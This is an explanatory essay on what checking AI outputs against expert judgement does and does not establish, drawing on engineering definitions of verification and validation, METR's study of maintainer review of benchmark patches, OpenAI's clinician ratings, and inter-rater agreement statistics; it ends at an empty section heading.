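# Validating AI outputs against human judgement: what the check establishes and what it does not

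## What is validation against human judgement, and how does it differ from verification?

Validation against human judgement means checking an AI system by comparing its outputs with the judgement of qualified people. Developers use it mostly for systems that write or give advice, where no answer key exists. The qualified people either rate the system's outputs or write their own answers, which the developer compares with the system's. Their ratings or answers are called the expert standard, and the group who supplied them is called the panel.

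Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer the public's questions about medicines. Before release, it gives the chatbot 300 questions of the kind it expects and sends the answers to five pharmacists, who mark each one acceptable or unacceptable and flag anything dangerous. The pharmacists accept 94 per cent. The company fixes the worst failures and announces that experts have validated the product. Whether "validated" is the right word depends on what the company asked the pharmacists to judge, for reasons engineers worked out long before such chatbots existed.

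A programmer can check a sorting routine with a few lines of code that test whether the list is in order, without asking human judges. Nobody has a similar test for whether an answer is good when a woman asks if she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. It depends on which tablets she takes and how well her kidneys work, and an answer can be accurate on both points and still leave her unsure what to do tonight. A pharmacist can weigh all this in a minute without being able to write down the rule.

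In *Software Engineering*, Barry Boehm (1979) repeated a warning from a 1961 paper by W.A. Hosier that it is easy to write a software specification nobody can show has been met. Hosier drew on American command-and-control projects of the 1950s, and his example was a requirement that a program "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". A requirement that a chatbot give good advice has the same fault.

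The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a proposal for a standard on AI evaluation. Its *Outline* (2025) identifies basic limits of the field: evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria at all, and they generally cannot prove formally how a large model will behave. One way round the problem is to ask people directly, for example by surveying users about their satisfaction instead of breaking satisfaction into small metrics that a machine can count. NIST warns that surveys may cost more and give less precise and less reliable results. Asking five pharmacists whether an answer is acceptable involves the same trade-off.

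### Building the product right, and building the right product

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it serves its intended use and the needs of the people it affects. Engineers still repeat the wording of this distinction from Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. GlobalSpec's extract from the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes it as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

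Boehm became interested in the second question because he had watched projects fail on it. In his 1979 survey, he described an order-processing system that its programmers had built with great discipline from a poorly chosen starting point. The customer found it more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced. Some medical information systems did worse. The doctors meant to use them found the first version so unacceptable that the whole product had to be scrapped. Boehm concluded that engineers have to help find the right specification as well as turn a specification into a correct program.

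Boehm did not treat verification as trivial, either. Its strictest form is a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, and he pointed to errors that other researchers had found in published proofs. He expected such methods to fall well short of a full guarantee.

The engineers' professional body IEEE (2025) maintains a standard on verification and validation, numbered 1012, which dates back to 1986. Under the current standard, engineers use verification to find out whether the output of each development step meets the requirements for that step, and validation to find out whether the finished product suits its intended use and meets "user needs". The wording has barely changed since the 1998 edition. "User needs" is a little narrow for AI, since the person harmed may not be the user. For example, a parent may ask the medicines chatbot about a dose that their child then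 takes.

NIST takes its definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, and arranges the terms in a hierarchy. Evaluation is the broad term, verification and validation are two kinds of evaluation with different goals, and testing is one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation. NIST notes that to validate a system, an evaluator has to know the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use it, while verification does not require this knowledge. This makes validation awkward for AI, because the developer of a model understands the model but often cannot see what resellers and customers will do with it, while the customer knows the use but lacks the technical knowledge. A panel hired by the developer may also lack knowledge of how the model will be used.

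How far the older vocabulary fits AI is still under discussion. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, holds in *AI Red Teaming* that evaluators must treat AI evaluation as part of software evaluation, even if the tools differ. NIST is more tentative. Its draft standard on AI testing and validation was still an outline at the end of July 2026. A week later, its announcement of a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), again invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

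Engineers outside AI also confuse the terms. In *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, a conference talk for systems engineers, Armstrong (2011) showed a slide that described validation as ensuring "compliance against an original requirement". That is close to the IEEE definition of verification.

### Three senses of one word

In machine learning, "validation" also has a meaning unrelated to users' needs. Developers usually divide their data, fit the model to a training set, and use a validation set to choose between candidate models or settings. A separate test set, not used in either step, then gives a fairer estimate of how the chosen version performs on new data. None of this requires consulting an expert or user, and a high "validation score" means only that the model did well on the data used for choosing. NIST makes a similar point about "test data", which in AI often just means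 inputs not used in training, whereas testing in the engineering sense is an evaluation with a specified procedure.

Validation has another meaning for researchers who build measuring instruments. They validate a questionnaire, a rubric or an automated grader by gathering evidence that its scores measure what they are supposed to measure. This checks the instrument and may not involve the AI system at all. A company could therefore truthfully write that it tuned its chatbot on a validation set, scored the answers with a validated questionnaire and validated the product with experts, and it would be making a different claim each time. From here on, "validation" without a qualifier has the engineering sense of checking that the system serves its intended use and the people it affects.

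### Patches that pass the tests and still get turned away

Programming shows unusually clearly how verification and validation can differ, because the specification is often a set of tests that a computer can run. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the code that should fix it. An automated grader then runs tests on the patched code, and the patch passes or fails. This is verification, with the tests as the specification.

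The maintainers who look after an open-source project apply another standard when someone offers them a patch as a pull request (PR). They decide whether to merge it into the project's main code, where they will have to maintain it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, which together supply 95 of the 500 problems. The four reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told where any patch came from. METR asked them to review much as they normally would and to give the main reason for each refusal.

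Maintainers sometimes turn down good work, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. All the human patches passed the automated tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

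On the adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for their inconsistency. METR also calculated a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. METR regards these horizons as unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but it is confident that the tests overstate them by a lot.

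The maintainers refused some patches that passed the tests because they contained bugs or did not solve the reported problem. Others solved it but broke something else in the project. Many fell short on code quality because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those conventions are also requirements, and some projects write them down, so part of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted reflects existing requirements that the tests left out. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the problem unsolved shows the difference between verification and validation more clearly, because the specification itself was wrong.

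Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from the 24-point gap. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025 and stronger ones have followed, so the current gap is unknown. The evidence on whether the gap was widening is also weak. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, and the difference shrinks to statistical noise when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time.

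Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests in coding benchmarks that were written to check one specific change. A patch that fixes the problem in another way can fail such a test. This matters for METR's method, which assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on a small extra set of failing patches and found a wrongly rejected fix in one of 27 problems. Those patches were not a random sample, but correcting for the error rate found in them left the results much the same.

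The "Verified" in the benchmark's name refers to an earlier human review that screened out tests that would reject valid fixes. In Boehm's terms, that was closer to validation, because the reviewers were asking whether the specification was a good one. They were looking for tests that were too strict, and METR's maintainers later found how many unacceptable fixes the remaining tests let through.

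### A rubric is a specification

Whether a check is verification or validation does not depend on whether a machine or a person performs it. In the METR study, machines happen to do the verifying and people the validating, but the pharmacists can do either.

Many developers give their experts a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, for the same reason that engineers made their requirements more precise. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, advised teams to replace vague requirements with testable ones. In his example, a requirement for "real-time response" to status queries became a limit of two seconds for one type of query, ten seconds for another and two minutes for a third. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether a system meets these limits, and two people who check will get the same answer. But meeting the limits doesn't show that two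 seconds is fast enough for the person waiting.

A rubric replaces "good advice" with specific criteria, as Boehm's table did for "real-time". For the medicines chatbot, the criteria might be that an answer must name any dangerous interaction, give no dose above the one on the label, and send the user to a doctor if certain symptoms appear. A pharmacist who scores answers against these criteria is verifying. She may need years of training to recognise the interaction, and her expertise makes the check more accurate, but she is still establishing whether the answer conforms to the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion about age, and a third of the users are parents asking about small children, the chatbot can get full marks for answers that are wrong for those children.

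Validation starts by checking whether the rubric captures what these users need. The company could ask the parents, or pharmacists who have seen the questions people really ask. It could also have a few pharmacists judge some answers without the rubric, then look closely at every answer where their verdict differs from the score. METR took this approach in its comparison, asking people with a stake in the outcome whether they would accept what had met a widely used pass mark.

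Removing the rubric from a review is not enough to make it validation, because NIST makes knowledge of use and context a condition of validation. A pharmacist who marks a chatbot's answers "acceptable" on her own judgement, without being told who will use the chatbot and for what, will apply the standard she uses with her own customers. Those customers are adults who talk to her in person and can answer her questions.

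Validation often leads to a better specification, but it is still distinct from verification. Users' needs could be seen as requirements that nobody has written down yet, so that verification is enough once the company adds a criterion about children to the rubric. But scoring outputs against the old rubric would not have produced that criterion, and the revised rubric may also leave out something users need. Boehm wanted projects to validate continuously to improve their specifications, having seen that on large projects most errors arise before anyone writes code. The older literature on quality contains the same distinction. SWEBOK's *Chapter 10*, part of a reference guide for software engineers, records one definition of quality as "conformance to requirements" and another as "fitness for use", and a product can meet the first without meeting the second.

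This can mislead readers even when nobody is dishonest. A developer might hire experts to score a chatbot's answers against the developer's own rubric, then publish the results as expert validation. Every statement in the write-up would be true, but readers would assume the experts had vouched for the chatbot's usefulness to patients, when they had vouched only for its conformity to the developer's criteria. It helps to check who wrote the criteria and whether anyone compared them with the needs of the people the system is for.

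### Reliability and validity

Measurement has its own pair of terms, reliability and validity, which do not correspond to verification and validation, despite the resemblance between "validity" and "validation". Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, whether or not it measures the right thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is perfectly reliable, and repeated weighings will not reveal the error unless the person also uses a different scale. The scale gives the wrong weight but measures weight loss accurately, because the error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. Validity therefore applies to a particular interpretation of a score, and the same scores can support one interpretation but not another.

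The benchmark behaves somewhat like the scale. Running the same tests twice on the same patch should give the same result, while the maintainers refused almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. The tests are far more consistent than the maintainers, but they are a worse measure of whether a project would take the patch. METR rejects the inference from a score of 60 per cent to the claim that a model can resolve 60 per cent of real problems in open-source software. It does not say that benchmarks carry no signal or that people should stop comparing models with them. The analogy with the scale is imperfect, since the benchmark's error differs between models. In METR's sample, GPT-5 lost noticeably more ground on code quality than the Anthropic models did.

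People who write rubrics often have to trade reliability against validity. If the pharmacists disagree about whether an answer is "appropriate", the company can replace that criterion with "mentions seeing a doctor". The disagreement will mostly disappear, but the company will also lose much of what it wanted to know. NIST notes that stripping detail out of a concept may make an evaluation more reliable but leave less to learn about the system, which compromises validity. Evaluators of language models have little settled practice to guide this trade-off. When NIST introduced its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices to support validity are "only beginning to emerge".

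### From the ratings to safe use

The company with the medicines chatbot wants to claim that the public can use it safely. Its evidence is 1,500 marks, one from each of five pharmacists on each of 300 answers. To support the claim, the company has to infer the panel's judgement from the marks, the quality of the answers from that judgement, and safe use from the quality of the answers.

To infer the panel's judgement from the marks, the company has to assume that the marks record what the pharmacists think. A tired pharmacist on her two-hundredth answer may tick "acceptable" out of habit, and two pharmacists may read the word "dangerous" differently. Statistics of agreement between raters are mainly evidence about this assumption. METR made a similar check by resubmitting human patches, which showed how much of a refusal rate comes from the reviewers and how much from the patches.

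The panel's judgement must also be right. Five other pharmacists might have drawn the line elsewhere, or all ten might share a belief that later research overturns. If the panel scored against a rubric, the rubric's omissions can also make the judgement wrong. Perfect agreement among the original five would not rule out any of these problems, because it is evidence only about what those five think.

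Finally, even if all the answers were good, the public will ask questions that were not among the company's 300. People may also skim the answers, or ask again until they like the reply, and no pharmacist will see this. NIST cautions that systems which seem to work well under evaluation may not do so in deployment, where people interact with them differently, and that results go out of date as conditions change. Evidence from actual use can be surprising. In 2025 METR published results showing that AI tools had slowed open-source developers down, at a time when the best models could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks this finding is slightly less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers.

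## How is a check against expert judgement carried out and scored?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports a large check on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to desired and undesired responses to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the guides, and OpenAI used them to post-train its model, which means training an already trained model further towards the behaviour the developer wants. Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 responses from the new version of GPT-5 and from earlier models, and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model.

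To produce a figure like this, a developer has to state a claim, choose cases, recruit experts, hide from them which model wrote what, collect their ratings, combine the ratings, and compare the result with something. A mistake at any of these steps can change the final percentage, and readers can't detect it from the percentage alone.

### The claim and the cases

The first step is to define success. In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) report that, in their experience, many companies building AI tools for their own staff rush into the technical work before anyone has done this. Experts often draw distinctions that engineers don't know about. A lawyer may distinguish a legally correct answer from one the company should give, and a personnel manager may insist that some accurate answers always include advice to consult a colleague. If the company doesn't settle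 these distinctions before rating begins, each expert will settle them privately.

OpenAI claimed that its new model produces fewer responses that fall short of the company's guides in difficult conversations on three topics. This is much narrower than a claim that ChatGPT is safe for people in distress. In the terms of the previous section, scoring responses against the guides is verification. The outside experts' review of the guides was validation, and OpenAI also uses the word "validate" for that step.

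A developer should also write down the plan before seeing any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers recommendations on AI evaluation from the literature, lists this practice as pre-registration. Without a fixed plan, a developer with three topics, several older models and a few ways of counting can report whichever comparison came out best, perhaps without realising it.

The next step is to choose the cases. Drawing conversations at random from real use yields few relevant ones when the problem is rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain roughly one. OpenAI therefore picked conversations that were likely to draw out undesired responses, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. In its later system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described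 its pre-release tests as closer to a "worst case". These tests typically use very long conversations in which the earlier turns already contain bad replies from past models.

Hard cases are useful for distinguishing two models, since both might score almost perfectly on easy ones, but they do not measure how often users get a bad response. They may also favour the newer model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new automated tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, then ran them retrospectively on the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Such a test includes many of the older models' weaknesses but few of the new model's, because nobody had looked for those yet.

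The mix of cases matters even when nobody has picked them for difficulty. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of them as about mental health. Of these, 26.8 per cent were about postpartum depression, 4.5 per cent about suicidal crisis and 0.9 per cent (three conversations) about psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its average score. The paper proposes publishing the make-up of the test and reporting scores for each subgroup.

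Results from outside OpenAI show how much a check can depend on the mix of cases it samples. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models were much better with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as role-play about suicide. A check that sampled only obvious crises would have missed these remaining problems.

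### The experts and what they know

A professional title does not guarantee that someone can judge the outputs at hand, so a developer that does not screen its experts may be relying on unqualified opinion. OpenAI screened its experts more carefully than most for *GDPval*, a test of AI systems on paid professional work from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) required at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the experts they recruited had 14 on average. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

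For the mental health check, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did one or more tasks, including writing ideal responses, giving general advice and rating the models. OpenAI did not report how many rated the models, or whether any of the raters had also helped write the material that shaped the model. A clinician who has written ideal responses may well prefer a model that imitates those responses.

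A smaller study documents these choices better. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, and Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked it against the ratings of six licensed clinicians: two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, with 8 to 21 years of clinical experience. All six first went through training and calibration to learn to apply the rubric in the same way. They worked for Spring Health, which also employs Bentley, so the panel was not independent of the people running the study.

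Untrained raters may disagree only because they read a criterion differently. Calibration training removes that noise but also teaches them one way of seeing the case. High agreement afterwards shows that other people can learn to apply the rubric consistently. It is weaker evidence that clinicians in general would reach the same verdicts without the training.

The size of the panel also matters. *CounselBench*, a test of answers to mental health questions, contains 2,000 expert evaluations and was developed with 100 professionals. In Bentley's study, six people supplied 270 ratings of whole conversations, so one unusually strict clinician could have shifted the results noticeably.

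Raters should not know which system produced which output. Someone who has read that the new model is safer may score it more generously, and someone who dislikes AI may mark down anything a machine wrote. Names are easy to remove, but a model's style can also identify it and is much harder to hide. Patwardhan and colleagues gave their graders unlabelled work and removed model names from the file names, but they concede that experts may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left these clues in because editing them out would have changed the work being tested.

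Bentley's clinicians did not know which chatbot they were rating either, but they worked through the conversations in blocks of 30, each from a single chatbot. If raters grow stricter or more tired over the weeks, the chatbot in the last block gets lower scores as a result. This matters little in a study of whether raters agree, but it would be a serious flaw in a ranking of chatbots, where conversations from all the systems should be shuffled together. OpenAI did not report whether its clinicians knew which responses came from the new model.

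### Rating, and combining the ratings

The simplest rating is a yes or a no, and OpenAI measured agreement on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. Bentley used a finer scheme, in which clinicians filled in a 30-item form on the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers produced a rating on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal but low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. The worst behaviour determined the rating, so kind replies could not offset a dangerous one.

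GDPval's experts instead ranked pieces of work against each other, so they did not have to decide where "acceptable" begins, a point on which raters often differ. But a ranking cannot show whether any of the work is good enough, since the better of two dangerous answers still wins. Careful ranking is also slow. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the design called for 1,980 per model, which comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time per model unless graders ranked several models' work in one sitting.

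Experts can also contribute at an earlier stage and leave the rating to a machine. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents OpenAI's more recent test of this kind, which relies on more than 80 licensed experts. For each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, two experts independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. An automated grader then applied the criteria, which raises the question of whether it did so as a clinician would.

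Human raters have to work alone under any scheme. If the second pharmacist can see the first one's mark, their agreement may mean only that she trusted her colleague. Someone should also check for drift, a gradual change in how a rater applies the criteria. Bentley's team calculated agreement after every block of 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback.

When each output has several ratings, the developer needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can affect the result. Bentley took the rating that at least two of three clinicians had given. The 90 conversations, each rated on five dimensions, produced 450 sets of three ratings. The clinicians were unanimous in 336 sets and split two to one in 113. In the remaining set all three differed, and Bentley used the psychologist's rating.

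A majority rule filters out one rater's mistake, but it can also filter out a real problem that only one rater noticed. If one of the five pharmacists checking the medicines chatbot flags an answer as dangerous because she knows of a rare interaction, and the other four accept it, the answer passes. A safety check could instead send every answer with even one "dangerous" flag to a second review, though this would produce many false alarms. OpenAI did not report how it combined the ratings when its clinicians disagreed about a response.

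### What to compare the result with

The pharmacists accepted 94 per cent of the chatbot's answers, but that number is hard to judge without a threshold for passing. The company might have set one in advance, such as no answers that two pharmacists call dangerous. If it sets the threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one the chatbot has already met.

OpenAI compared the new GPT-5 with the August version of GPT-5 in the automated tests and the estimates from live traffic, but with the older GPT-4o in the clinicians' figures.

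| Topic | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o | Automated score: August GPT-5, then new GPT-5 | Live traffic: estimated fall in responses short of the guides, against August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 responses) | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50%, then 97% | about 80% |

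The clinicians' 39 per cent reduction does not measure the same improvement as the rise from 27 to 92 per cent in the automated scores. That rise means that failures fell from 73 per cent with the August GPT-5 to 8 per cent with the new model, a reduction of about 89 per cent. If the clinicians had rated the same conversations by the same standard, the new model would have failed 8 per cent of the time, and a 39 per cent reduction would mean that GPT-4o had failed about 13 per cent of the time. The August GPT-5 would then have been more than five times as bad as the older GPT-4o. That is conceivable, but it is much more likely that the conversations or the standards differed.

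A percentage reduction also doesn't show the starting rate. A fall of 39 per cent could take undesired responses from 10 per cent to about 6, or from 80 per cent to about 49, and most people would be much more willing to release the first model. OpenAI gave no absolute rates for the clinicians' ratings. It also said the clinicians had compared the new model with "previous models", but published a figure only for GPT-4o.

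Using an older model as the baseline can show improvement, but not that the newer model is good enough. A human baseline gets closer to showing that. The medicines company could ask other pharmacists to answer the same 300 questions, mix their answers with the chatbot's, and have the panel mark them all blind. The chatbot's 94 per cent would look respectable if the panel accepted 90 per cent of the pharmacists' answers, but poor if it accepted 99 per cent. METR did something similar when it gave maintainers human patches to review alongside the models'. OpenAI had the material for such a comparison, because some of its clinicians had written ideal responses, but it reported no human score.

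In GDPval, graders compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task, so every rating includes a human baseline. They judged 47.6 per cent of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, to be as good as the professional's or better. Because this figure counts ties as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 per cent.

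The value of a human baseline depends on the conditions under which people worked. In a newer test described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians had unlimited time and access to the web, which makes them a stronger baseline than doctors working between appointments. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) relies on simulated cases, which may weaken the baseline by removing some of the advantages human audiologists have with a real patient.

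*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that researchers should specify which human population they mean. A claim that a model is "better than pharmacists" could be based on a comparison with twelve pharmacists from one hospital chain.

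### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

All these comparisons assume that the ratings mean roughly the same thing whoever gives them. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable, and called this "fair" reliability. The figure is a percentage agreement, the simplest measure there is:

*percentage agreement = outputs to which both raters gave the same rating ÷ all outputs rated by both*

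With more than two raters, researchers usually average the agreement rate over all pairs of raters. But two raters who pay no attention will also agree quite often. If each ticks "desirable" at random on 80 per cent of responses, they will agree on "desirable" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of responses and on "undesirable" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, a total of 68 per cent agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most agreement above chance that the raters could have reached:

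*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)*

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no rating, if the first rater says yes to a share p₁ of outputs and the second to a share p₂, then

*Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. At 75 per cent agreement, which is inside OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how often the clinicians call responses desirable. If both do so for 80 per cent of responses, chance agreement is 68 per cent and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.22. If both do so for half of the responses, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.50.

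Two clinicians might rate the same 200 responses and agree on 150, with each clinician alone in calling 25 of the other 50 undesirable. If each calls half of the 200 responses desirable, the first clinician calls 100 undesirable and the second agrees about 75 of those. If each calls 80 per cent desirable, the first calls 40 undesirable and the second agrees about only 15. Bad responses matter most in a safety check, and in this second case each clinician does not confirm most of the responses the other calls undesirable, even though they agree on 75 per cent of responses overall.

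The table gives kappa for both ends of OpenAI's range and for 75 per cent, assuming both raters call the same share of responses desirable.

| Percentage agreement | 50% called desirable | 70% called desirable | 80% called desirable | 85% called desirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

So the published range is compatible with both decent agreement and no agreement beyond chance. OpenAI gave neither kappa nor the share of responses that clinicians called desirable, and readers can't calculate either without the other. OpenAI may have used the word "fair" in its everyday sense, or as a label for kappa, in which case it most commonly means a value between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI meant the label, then at 75 per cent agreement its clinicians would have put roughly 70 to 80 per cent of responses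 in a single category.

Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters. As a chatbot improves and bad responses become rare, chance agreement rises, and kappa can fall even though the clinicians are as careful as before. A low kappa on a very good chatbot is therefore less worrying than it looks, and kappas from different tests are hard to compare. For this reason, it is sensible to publish observed and chance agreement along with kappa. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports 96.2 per cent observed agreement between its automated grader and human raters, 57.6 per cent agreement expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.911. Readers can calculate the kappa from the first two figures, to within rounding.

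### When kappa does not fit

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both rate every output using unordered categories, such as "desirable" and "undesirable". Many checks have other designs, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out which statistic suits which design. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters, who may change from one output to the next as long as each output gets the same number of ratings.

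Krippendorff's alpha is more general than kappa. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, for instance when a clinician drops out halfway. It can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. On a scale from best practice to high potential for harm, a disagreement between neighbouring ratings can count for less than one between the two ends, while ordinary kappa treats them the same.

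Bentley measured agreement among the clinicians with alpha and got 0.77. From the published splits, pairs of clinicians agreed about 83 per cent of the time. That is not far above OpenAI's range, but Bentley's clinicians chose from four ratings, and chance alone would have produced agreement only about a quarter of the time. If the rating had been yes-or-no and 80 per cent of responses had been called desirable, the same 83 per cent would have given a kappa of only 0.47.

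Even a suitable statistic can mislead if the scoring rules produce some of the agreement automatically. Under Bentley's rubric, when a clinician found no risk in a conversation, the other four dimensions were automatically rated "not relevant", so two clinicians who both found no risk agreed on all five dimensions. To check for this, Bentley recalculated alpha without the automatic ratings, and treated each conversation as a unit when estimating the margin of error.

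The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for scores on a continuous scale, such as a mark out of 100. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the raters or noise. Some versions measure only whether raters put the outputs in the same order. Others measure absolute agreement, so they are also lower when one rater gives every output ten marks fewer than her colleagues do. A developer with a fixed pass mark needs a version that measures absolute agreement.

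The audiology study used an ICC because its raters gave scores. Two of four raters scored each consultation without knowing whether it came from the AI or a human, and the researchers also checked whether the AI's lead depended on any single rater. An ICC can be very low even when the raters are well qualified. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric, and one of their ICCs was only 0.087.

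Many developers report none of these statistics. Caban examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found no chance-corrected figure in 26 of them. He picked the papers to cover particular kinds of work and faults, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### What "substantial" means

Researchers who report kappa usually attach a word to it. Most of these words come from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses this scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Other medical researchers use different scales. In *A Test of Reliability*, a study of diagnoses by cranial physicians, a kappa of 0.70 is "moderate" and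 0.50 is "weak". *Siblings’ life aspirations in the context of Duchenne muscular dystrophy* cites a scale on which 0.70 is "good", and says that no rule of thumb for kappa is generally accepted.

Caban objects to using the Landis–Koch scale for AI because it was made for human raters in behavioural science. He proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 where the score decides whether a system goes into use. The clinicians' alpha of 0.77 in Bentley's study is above the minimum of 0.70 that Bentley had adopted but below Caban's highest minimum. Linking the minimum to the consequences makes more sense than using one scale for every purpose, but these values are also proposals, and nobody has shown that fewer people come to harm when alpha is 0.80 than when it is 0.77.

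Kappa measures how much the raters agree with each other, but ordinary kappa doesn't take into account what they disagree about. Two clinicians could score above 0.80, which Landis and Koch call "almost perfect", and still disagree about every response to a user with a suicide plan, if such users are rare enough in the sample.

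## What does a score mean when the experts disagree?

The medicines company's 94 per cent means that 90 of the 1,500 marks were rejections, but those rejections could be distributed in different ways. If all five pharmacists rejected the same 18 answers, the company knows what to fix. If one strict pharmacist rejected 90 answers that her four colleagues accepted, the company has to find out whether she made mistakes, read the instructions differently, or holds a standard that the others don't share.

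*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) matches each of these causes with a different remedy. Raters who slip or misunderstand the task need better training and quality control, and unclear instructions need rewriting. When raters hold different values, somebody has to decide how to take account of them. The causes are hard to tell apart, partly because rewriting an unclear instruction often means choosing between values. A company that only takes a majority vote doesn't find out which cause produced the disagreement.

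### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

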